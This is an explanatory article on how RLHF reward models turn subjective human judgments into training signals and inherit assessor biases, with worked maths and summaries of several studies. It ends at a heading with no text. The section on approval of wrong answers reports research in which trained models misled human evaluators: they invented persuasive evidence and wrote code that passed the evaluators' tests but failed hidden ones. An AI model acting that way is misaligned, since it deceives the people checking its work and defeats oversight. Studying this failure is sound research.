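# Reward Models Trained on Subjective Human Preferences and the Assessor Biases They Inherit

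## How human judgments become a reward signal

A reward model is a neural network that scores a piece of text by how much people would like it. Developers train one on records of human choices, usually between two answers to the same request, and then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI researchers applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020 and to general instructions in 2022, and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

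People train reward models on human judgments when nobody can write down a rule for what counts as good. In *Lecture 8* of his online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. There is no answer key for this, as there would be for a sum. Writing a poem, a story or a joke is an open-ended task, meaning one that many different outputs can satisfy, and the only available measure of success is what somebody thinks of the result. So the reward model learns from people's opinions, which depend partly on the text and partly on who reads it and in what circumstances.

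### From a choice to a label

Suppose a developer wants a language model to write better short stories. The developer prompts it with "Write a short story about a woman who inherits a piano", and the model writes two stories. In the first, the woman cannot play, keeps the piano through one winter and sells it to a neighbour. In the second, she finds letters under the lid and learns that her aunt was a spy. Ruth, who is paid to compare stories, reads both and picks the one with the letters.

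Ruth is an assessor, a person whose judgment of an output serves as training or test data. Her choice is a preference judgment, a term that also covers a rating or vote later converted into a choice between two outputs. Lambert's lecture describes several ways of collecting such judgments. Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie option, so assessors had to favor one output. Public chatbot comparisons allow ties, and some products collect only a thumbs up or down. Most developers then discard the gradations and keep only a label. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the stored record usually consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. This format omits Ruth's identity, her reasons and any sign of whether she hesitated.

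The number of people behind such a dataset can be small. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The training data for their reward model covered some 33,000 prompts. An assessor ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and each ranking breaks down into every possible pair, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so a single prompt could add as many as 36 comparisons that all reflect one person's taste.

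### From labels to a score

The reward model has to turn these labels into a number for each story, including stories that no assessor has read. The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It starts from the assumption that every output has a hidden score, and it makes the probability of preferring output *x* to output *y* depend only on the difference between their scores:

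$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Say the reward model currently gives the letters story 1.3 and the quiet story 0.5. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that an assessor will pick the letters story 69% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%.

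Training compares the prediction with the label. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

averaged over the whole dataset. Ruth chose the letters, to which the model had given a 69% chance, so her label costs about 0.37. Had she chosen the quiet story, with its predicted chance of 31%, the cost would have been about 1.17, and training would have moved the two scores harder in the opposite direction. Statisticians will recognise this as logistic regression on score differences, which is how *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it.

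Now let ten assessors read the same pair, and let seven of them pick the letters. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising this loss pulls the model's predicted win rates toward the win rates in the data. A 70% win rate corresponds to a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the developer had recruited ten other people, of whom only three liked the letters. The best-fitting difference would then be −0.85. The stories and the formula are the same, and the ranking has flipped. (In practice a reward model fits thousands of pairs with one set of parameters, so no single difference comes out this exactly.)

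The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 1.3 means nothing in isolation. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores until the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The formula also assumes, for convenience, that each output has one hidden score. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It has no term for the assessor, so developers who use it in this form are pooling, which means fitting one reward model to everybody's judgments as if a single person had made them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the result is not a neutral "human preference".

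### Two designs

The most common reward model is a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with a small layer that outputs a single number. The whole network is then trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes this as the default architecture. The number normally comes from the network's internal state at the final token (a token is a word or a piece of one), when the network has processed the prompt and the complete response. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built this way from a model with 72 billion parameters. It was trained for only one pass through the human preference pairs because longer training gave worse results.

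A generative reward model keeps the ability to write. It receives instructions on how to judge, the prompt and usually both stories, and it writes a verdict. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the model answers immediately, and the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers show how strongly it prefers one. In the other, it writes out its reasoning before naming a winner. The models in *Think-RM* (2025) can also answer on a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign gives the winner and the size gives the strength of the preference. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that writes down the type of judgment, a rubric and an evaluation before it ends with A, B or a tie. Its developers trained it on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before using it to train a larger model.

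A verdict about a pair only compares two stories. To score a single story, a developer can, for instance, count how often it wins against others written for the same prompt, or ask the generative model to grade it on its own.

The choice of design somewhat affects whose taste the reward carries. In the scoring design, that taste comes mostly from the people who labeled the data. In the generative design, it also comes from whoever wrote the judging instructions. A widely used judge prompt that the RLHF Book reproduces lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. A fiction editor might have listed different ones. Some developers skip the human labels and prompt an existing language model to judge. Written reasons make a verdict easier to inspect, but a generative model that learned from Ruth's choices still predicts what she would choose.

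### From the score to the policy

The policy is the language model the developer wants to improve. During training, the policy repeatedly writes a story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring stories more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the reward model has learned to score stories with hidden letters above those with quiet endings, the policy will gradually write more stories with hidden letters.

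Developers usually hold the policy back a little. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the reward for a story *s* is

$$R(s) = r(s) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)}$$

where π(*s*) is the probability that the current policy would write that story, π₀(*s*) is the probability under the policy as it stood before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.1 and a story that has become 20 times more likely than it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, so a score of 1.3 counts as 1.0. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy from producing text quite unlike anything on which the reward model was trained, where its scores are least reliable.

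Ouyang and colleagues ran this loop on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, using the reward model to score every output. They could also collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the cycle, though most of their comparisons came from earlier models. The reward model therefore applied the 40 contractors' preferences to far more text than the contractors had read.

### Bias compared with what?

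Some tasks, such as arithmetic or writing a program that must pass a test, have ground truth, meaning an answer or check that settles whether an output is correct, whatever any assessor thinks. For these verifiable tasks, a developer can often reward correct answers directly, without modeling anyone's preferences. When human assessors do judge such tasks, anyone with the right answer can prove their mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an assessor who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong.

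Nobody can prove Ruth wrong about the piano. Her colleague Tomas picks the quiet story, and each would make the same choice again next month. This is a taste difference, a stable disagreement between assessors in which neither is mistaken. "Bias" is therefore an awkward word for stories, because it implies that someone has strayed from a correct value.

Assessor bias is a systematic dependence of judgments on who judges or under what conditions. It is measured against a correct value, which is set by the population or standard that the reward is meant to represent. Suppose 70% of the hired assessors prefer the letters. If the stories are for readers of thrillers, and 70% of those readers would also prefer the letters, the assessors show no bias on this pair. If the stories are for subscribers to a literary magazine, of whom 40% would prefer the letters, the same labels overstate the preference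 for the plot twist by 30 percentage points. A developer might instead choose a panel of experts, such as fiction editors, as the standard and get a third answer. To measure the effect of conditions, the natural comparison is with the same person on another day. If Ruth picks the letters when she is tired and the quiet story when she is rested, something other than her settled taste is affecting the labels.

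Choosing the reference group means deciding whom the model should serve, and more data cannot settle that decision. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their assessors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, that the researchers wrote the labelling instructions, and that OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts. They presented their method as a way to align a model to a specific reference group and did not claim that this was the right group.

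Machine-learning papers often use "bias" to mean something other than assessor bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) uses it for a reward model's tendency to score answers higher for surface features such as length, bold type or exclamation marks, regardless of their quality. A tendency to reward length is also an assessor bias if the hired assessors like long stories and the intended readers don't.

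Judgments can depend on the assessor in roughly three ways.

- **Background** is what people have learned and done. Someone who has read two hundred spy novels may see the letters coming from the first paragraph and find them tired.
- **Social context** is the company and setting in which people judge. Ruth might laugh at a joke because everyone else in the room is laughing, then shrug at the same joke when she reads it alone.
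- **Traits** are lasting features of a person's character. Somebody who dislikes loose ends will tend to mark down a story that stops without explaining itself.

The boundaries between setting, background and traits are loose, since a person's character affects what they read and who they spend time with. The remedies still differ, because a developer can change the setting in an afternoon but usually has to recruit other people to change the background or traits.

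### Measuring agreement

Before fitting a reward model, a developer will want to know how much the assessors agree. The percentage of matching choices overstates agreement, because two people choosing at random would match fairly often. The usual correction is kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

Let Ruth and Tomas judge 100 pairs, each made up of one story with a twist and one quiet story.

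| | Tomas picks the twist | Tomas picks the quiet story | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth picks the twist | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Ruth picks the quiet story | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, or 70%. But Ruth picks the twist 60% of the time and Tomas 70%, so even if their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would land on the twist in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs and both on the quiet story in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Chance alone gives 54%. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

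$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

Kappa is 1 for full agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when two people agree less often than chance would predict. Ouyang and colleagues put raw agreement among their assessors at about 73%. If either response in a pair were equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.46.

A low kappa does not show why people disagree. Tomas may have different taste, or he may have stopped reading after the first page. Assessors with a high kappa can also be biased. Ruth and Tomas could agree on all 100 pairs, for a kappa of 1, because both grew up reading spy novels, and a reward model fitted to their choices would still be poor at predicting what the magazine's subscribers want to read.

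## Finding out how much of the task has a right answer

Before recruiting assessors, a developer can work out how much of the task needs their opinion. Even the piano story has requirements that can be checked without it. If the prompt sets an 800-word limit, a program can count the words. A requirement such as "the ending should follow from earlier events" is too loose for a simple program, but a person or a language model can judge whether a story meets it. Two stories may meet every such requirement equally well, and Ruth may still prefer one without being able to explain why, in which case the developer can learn her preference only by having her choose.

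Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call these the verifiable, articulable and tacit parts of a preference. Developers can use the size of each part to decide what to build. A program can reward the verifiable part and written criteria can reward the articulable part, but the tacit part needs a reward model that learns from people's choices. Assessors also make different errors in each part, so a remedy that works in one can be useless in another.

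### What extra assessors can fix

Suppose assessors have to say whether 17 × 24 is 408. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The same calculation for five assessors gives 94.2%. A developer can improve accuracy here by hiring more people, but only if their mistakes are independent and each person is right more than half the time. If most people tend to make the same error on a question, so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right just 31.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

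Now suppose that 60% of the intended readers prefer the story with the letters and 40% prefer the quiet one. A majority of five randomly chosen readers will prefer the letters 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The larger panel identifies the majority preference more reliably, but four in ten readers still prefer the quiet story. A Bradley–Terry model fits such labels with a score difference of about 0.41, the same difference it would fit if 60% of assessors had got a sum right. The labels alone don't distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to know in advance which one applies.

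Written criteria fall somewhere between. Suppose Tomas fails the letters story because its ending comes from nowhere, and Ruth points to a line he missed in the second paragraph about the aunt's postcards from Vienna. Tomas made an error, and he corrects his rating. But the two may also disagree about how much preparation an ending needs, which the wording of the criterion does not settle. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's inspections reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. Agreement also cannot reveal whether the criterion itself leaves out something readers care about.

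### Rewards that need no assessor

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares the policy's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rest of the training loop is unchanged. No assessor judges the outputs, so the reward doesn't reflect an assessor's taste in them, although people still choose the problems and write the tests. In practice, the reward often also includes simple rules about format and length. Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with checkable rewards for mathematics and code and a reward model for general requests.

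For the piano story, a reward based only on checkable requirements could test for a piano, a woman and a length under 800 words. A furniture advertisement could meet all three without telling a story. It is unclear how much of what readers want such checks would miss, and the amount might differ a good deal between a story, a joke and a proof.

### Three predictors of the same choices

To estimate this, Spangher and colleagues assembled CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments. It covers seven fields (coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour) and supports 42 prediction tasks. The team collected decisions that people had made before the study. These were verdicts by gatekeepers (such as a software maintainer accepting a code change), selections by experts (such as a best-of list) and votes by communities (such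 as upvotes on Reddit). Only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, and the rest are mostly totals of votes and other engagement.

A typical task is to predict whether a story was popular with voters on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from one another's ideas. The team tried to predict each outcome in three ways.

- The **program predictor** uses only measurements that a program can make.
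- The **criteria predictor** adds scores for written criteria. A language model reads the text with one criterion at a time and answers 1, 0.5, 0 or "not applicable".
- The **full predictor** is a language model with 8 billion parameters that learns from the texts and the recorded outcomes directly. One version also receives the criterion scores, and the team reports whichever version does better.

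The predictors are nested, meaning that each should be able to use everything available to the one before. The verifiability gap is what the criteria predictor gains over the programs. The articulability gap is what the full predictor gains over the criteria. In the authors' notation, the whole preference for a text *X* is

$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

where *V*, *A* and *T* are the verifiable, articulable and tacit parts, and ε contains both noise and personal preference.

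The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The share of the predictable preference that words can capture is therefore

$$\text{share in words} = \frac{AUC_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{AUC_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

On story votes, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the criteria account for 0.165/0.292, or about 57%, of what the full predictor could predict. The other 43% could be learned only from the choices. Because 0.792 is well below 1, all three predictors missed much of what made one story more popular than another.

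### Could better criteria close the gap?

A gap might mean that nobody has thought of the right criteria yet, so Spangher and colleagues used four automated methods to look for them. In one, a language model reads texts with their outcomes, proposes criteria that might explain them, and then proposes more after seeing the cases the current set gets wrong. On story votes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

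To bound the value of criteria still missing, the team borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If the last round of search raised the AUC by *G*, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the value still to be found is at most about

$$G \times \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round added 0.006 and 40% of its proposals were new, further searching could add at most about 0.004. The formula assumes that searches tend to find valuable criteria first, so one rare and important criterion could make the estimate too low. The team tested the bound on seven past searches by cutting them off early, at 30 points in all, and the later gains stayed within it every time. For votes on jokes, the bound was 0.022, so more searching could raise the criteria's score from 0.721 to as much as 0.743, which would close more than half of the gap to the full predictor's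 0.760.

The full predictor might also rely on features that have nothing to do with quality. For example, if horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more voters, a model could predict votes from the use of first person without learning anything about quality. The team looked for such features, removed some from the texts, and made comparisons within groups that shared others. In a stricter test, they subtracted from the full predictor's score everything it shared with a list of suspect variables. For story votes, this lowered the AUC from 0.792 to about 0.74, still well above that of the criteria.

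In the stricter test, the full predictor stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks: story votes, citations of academic papers and one measure of agreement with public comments on regulations. For joke votes it fell to 0.641, below the criteria. The authors consider the test deliberately harsh, because a longer story may also be a better one, and subtracting the effect of length then removes some quality too. That is fair, but the evidence for a tacit part is still considerably stronger for stories than for jokes or mathematics.

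### Code and mathematics

The table gives results for seven of the tasks. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Outcome to predict | Programs | With criteria | Full predictor | Share in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change accepted on GitHub | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Answer accepted on Stack Overflow | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Answer accepted on Math Stack Exchange | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
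| Votes on Math Stack Exchange answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Votes on r/WritingPrompts stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Place on a best-of list for short fiction | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | no gap |
| Votes on r/Jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |

The criteria left up to 28% of the predictable preference in code and 26% in mathematics unexplained, even though these are the usual examples of tasks with right answers. The GitHub figure is provisional because the team trained that predictor differently from the others. People who accept code or vote for a proof want more than correctness. The criteria that best predicted an accepted mathematics answer were whether each step was justified, whether the argument was brief and whether it relied on hidden assumptions.

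Spangher and colleagues found that automated correctness checks barely predicted which answer an asker would accept on Math Stack Exchange, a site where people answer one another's mathematics questions. The AUC was 0.55 at best. One likely reason is that most of the competing answers were correct, or looked correct to the asker, so the choice depended on something else. They also tested solutions to contest problems, where the outcome to predict was whether a solution followed the same approach as the reference solution. Checking the final answer had some predictive value there (AUC 0.649), but adding it to simple measurements of the text did not improve the prediction, evidently because correct solutions read differently from incorrect ones.

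The "programs" column does not show the share of a task that has a right answer. Of the 940 measurements the programs used, only 17 verified a fact about the text, such as whether the code passed its tests. All 17 belonged to the GitHub task, and the tests applied to under 4% of its items. Nearly all the rest were surface statistics such as length, structure and word choice. One program meant to measure plot in stories combined the number of words, the number of paragraphs and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" were at least nearly as common later in the story as in its opening third. A minute-by-minute account of a plumbing repair could score very well on it. Such a program always gives the same text the same score, but that score is not ground truth about the plot.

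### Stories and jokes

Story votes had one of the widest gaps, and an example shows what the criteria left out. The team generated stories for a prompt about a necromancer and had two predictors rank a pool of 22. The criteria predictor's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The full predictor's top story was a first-person confession with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth. Over 7,236 generated stories, the criteria predictor tended to favor escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full predictor favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

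Those stories were machine-written and had no votes, but for human-written stories Spangher and colleagues could compare the predictors with real votes. When the two predictors picked different stories for the same prompt, the voters' favorite was the full predictor's pick about 1.5 times as often as the criteria predictor's. So the choices contained some useful information that the criteria had missed, though not enough to make the full predictor reliable on any one pair.

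The Wigleaf Top 50, an annual best-of list of very short fiction, had no articulability gap. A gap of zero can mean that the criteria captured everything or that the full predictor learned little. Here the full predictor reached 0.593 and the criteria 0.605, so neither predicted the editors' selections well, and the team had only 1,568 stories to work with. These scores don't support the conclusion that editors' taste can be written down while the crowd's can't.

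Across all 28 tasks with a full predictor, expert selections had the smallest gaps and community votes the largest. Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). The paper connects this to sociologist Harry Collins's idea that groups share norms that change too often for anyone to write down. That reading is plausible, but expert selections were also the hardest outcomes to predict, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

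On r/Jokes, criteria captured about 85% of the predictable signal in the votes, which surprised the researchers because they had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to describe. Two of the strongest criteria were "misdirection and reveal", which asks whether a joke sets up one reading and then flips to another, and "virality/shareability". The second asks the judge to predict a joke's popularity, but its definition contains little of the knowledge needed to do so. The language model brings that knowledge from its training data, as the paper acknowledges when it describes articulability as relative to the judge. Similarly, a developer who writes "funny to our readers" on a score sheet has put the preference into words, but the judge still has to know what those readers find funny.

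Programs did much worse on humour. In the median humour task, criteria captured 85% of the predictable preference and programs captured 30%. A judge with written criteria (the idea behind rubric-based rewards) may therefore recover most of what a model could learn from votes on jokes, but checkable rewards would miss most of it.

### Limits of observed choices

Spangher and colleagues observed these judgments in real decisions rather than eliciting them under controlled conditions. The advantage is that the editors and voters were making choices that mattered to them and weren't performing for a researcher. But an outcome can depend on much besides the text. Citations partly measure attention, a maintainer may reject good code that doesn't suit the project's plans, and Reddit votes have their own problems as training labels.

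The larger limitation for studying assessor bias is that the term ε combines personal taste with noise. If Ruth upvotes the letters story and Tomas downvotes it, their votes cancel out, and we cannot tell from the total whether they have stable but opposite tastes or Tomas clicked the wrong arrow. Separating taste from noise requires several judgments with a record of who made each, which the team had only for peer review. There, the average recommendation of half of a paper's reviewers predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the best predictor that used only the text. The "tacit" part is thus a preference that a crowd shares and cannot easily state, and it excludes tastes particular to an individual such as Ruth.

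The criteria came from automated searches and existing guides. No fiction editor or comedy writer wrote any for the study, and such experts might state more than the searches found. The study also doesn't claim to show that the gap is tacit knowledge in the philosophers' sense. It rules out several other explanations, and the gap remains.

A developer can run a smaller version of the same comparison with a few thousand recorded choices by the intended readers, some held back for testing, and a predictor of each type. If both predictors do well and the full one does no better than the one based on criteria, criteria may be enough. A small gap between the two doesn't guarantee this. The gap was smaller for accepted mathematics answers than for mathematics votes, yet relying on the criteria led to more wrong picks for accepted answers, probably because the competing answers were closer in quality.

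### When people approve wrong answers

Even when a task has a right answer, the reward may come from human approval. If an assessor prefers a chatbot's answer to a medical or legal question because it is convincing, training strengthens whatever made it convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes.

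The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a contest problem. Each model had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. For the passage questions, they trained the model against two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments and one that had learned from general chatbot comparisons on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot had written two or three easy tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests available.

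The evaluators were 10 students with experience in Python and 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors. They judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
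|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so approval rose there entirely because wrong outputs became more convincing. Taking a majority vote of five evaluators would have raised the 58.5% error rate to about 66%, if that rate applied equally to every question and the errors were independent.

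Wen and colleagues also found that, after training, the arguments contained fewer contradictions and used more persuasive invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on writing tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on passage questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

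For comparison, the team trained the models with a reward for actual correctness. The share of correct outputs went up, and wrong outputs gained far less approval than they had under the other rewards. This suggests that the cause was the approval-based reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The size of the effect probably depends on the setup. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The model may not have seen the passages at all, since the paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and answer options as its input, though some of the arguments quote the passage. Without the passage, the model would have had little chance of finding more right answers, and arguing better would have been the easiest way to raise its score. For the programming task, the researchers used a reward that imitated human checking,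 although it matched evaluators' judgments almost as closely as the evaluators matched each other.

A later experiment had more mixed results. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model and measured the trained model's accuracy against ground truth. Ordinary training barely changed its accuracy or its expressed confidence. They then tried to correct the reward model's bias toward long answers by subtracting a length penalty, which at the lower of two settings took 8 points off a 200-token answer. The answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam held steady.

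Lamparth and colleagues used no human evaluators, so they did not test whether people found the wrong answers more convincing, and their experiment does not replicate the earlier one. It does suggest that training on a learned reward does not necessarily make a model less accurate, and that trying to correct one bias can bring out another. They noticed the problem only because the questions had known answers.

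Stories have no known answers to check against. If assessors approve of a policy's stories more often after training, the stories may have improved, or the policy may have been trained to produce whatever appeals to a hurried reader. The two overlap, since appealing to readers is much of what a story is for. The nearest equivalent to a convincing wrong answer is a story that Ruth picks after a three-minute skim but would reject if she read it to the end. To catch it, the developer would need to give her more time or ask somebody whose reading they trust more than hers.

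## Choosing between trained writers and general readers to judge stories

A developer who doubts Ruth's hurried verdicts might instead hire people trained in writing, who cost more than general readers and may like different stories. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two groups' preferences in a preregistered study where both judged the same excerpts.

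The trained readers were 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programs, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The general readers were 516 college graduates born in the United States or Britain. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

Each excerpt was at most 450 words long and imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The 28 writers produced three excerpts per author. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 passages by the author, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each, and compared these models' excerpts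 with the human ones.

Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order and did not know which was which. Nobody judged their own excerpt. Readers chose the excerpt that was better written overall or, when shown the author's original passage, the one closer to that author's style. Three trained readers and 19 to 21 general readers answered each question about each pair, which gave 10,920 judgments.

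### Opposite labels for the same text

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds of the human excerpt are the same fraction upside down. Dividing one by the other gives

$$OR = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and anything above 1 favors AI. Because the ratio is the square of the odds, it looks more lopsided than the choices behind it. A ratio of 4 means the AI excerpt wins two choices out of three. The win rates the researchers report for the fine-tuned models match this conversion.

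The table shows the results for writing quality. The last column gives the score difference that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to each win rate, equal to half the logarithm of the odds ratio.

| AI text | Assessors | Odds ratio (95% interval) | AI excerpt chosen | AI score minus human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 (0.06–0.28) | 27% | −1.02 |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 (1.53–2.15) | 57% | +0.30 |
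| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 (1.16–3.02) | 58% | +0.31 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 (4.41–6.66) | 70% | +0.85 |

With prompted text, a reward model fitted to the trained readers would score the human excerpts about one point higher on average, while one fitted to the general readers would score the AI excerpts slightly higher. Policies trained on these two rewards from the same starting point would move in different directions. With fine-tuned text, both groups prefer the AI excerpts, the general readers by a wider margin.

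Judgments of style moved similarly. With fine-tuning, the trained readers' odds ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16, and the general readers' rose from 1.06, which showed no clear preference, to 16.65.

Pooling the two groups' quality judgments would mostly reflect the general readers' choices, because each prompted pair had 19 general readers and only 3 trained ones. The AI excerpts get about 53% of the pooled choices. A developer who saw only that figure would see a near tie and wouldn't know that the trained readers had rejected the AI text by almost three to one.

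*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a smaller comparison with the same 28 writers and 131 general readers, this time counting the majority verdict on each pair. After fine-tuning, the AI excerpt won 62% of pairs among the writers and 69% among the general readers. The difference was not significant, but a gap of that size is hard to detect with only 90 pairs. The larger study did find a significant difference, so fine-tuning seems to have reduced the disagreement between the groups but not eliminated it.

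### What the trained readers objected to

A reward model receives only the text, so it has to learn these preferences from features of the writing, possibly including cliché. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones as AI-written. Among prompted excerpts, trained readers were less likely to choose those with high Pangram scores, while general readers showed no such tendency.

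The researchers then estimated that the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the trained readers' aversion before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. Three measured features of style, including cliché, together accounted for about a quarter of the aversion before fine-tuning. A developer who only deducted points for clichés would therefore miss most of what the trained readers disliked. The estimates are correlational, and excerpts full of clichés may have had other faults that nobody measured.

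Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers, in their written explanations, tended to praise writing that flowed well, was organized and was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying what made it so. The trained readers wrote longer explanations (an average of 126 words, against 79) and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's voice, what the passage revealed about a character's inner life, the imagery and the sentence structure.

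One pair of excerpts concerned a man named Kant who comes out to his family and coworkers by email. A trained reader preferred the second excerpt because its internet slang let the character's own voice into the narration. A general reader had to reread that excerpt and preferred the first for its simple language. Another general reader asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for very long sentences, so this would be a poor reason to mark down the imitation's style, but it is good evidence of whether the reader enjoyed it.

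Sometimes the two groups agreed for different reasons. When judging imitations of Marilynne Robinson, a trained reader and a general reader both chose the excerpt by the fine-tuned model. The trained reader cited the repeated sentence openings and their rhythm, while the general reader cited one beautiful image about a berry.

These explanations should be read with some caution. MFA students learn to write critiques, and they earned more than the general readers in the main study, so their longer comments don't prove that they read more closely. People may also give reasons that had little to do with their choice. In an interview after the study, one of the writers said she had mostly looked for readability and worried that she had picked the easier text over the more original one.

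### Are general readers just noisy?

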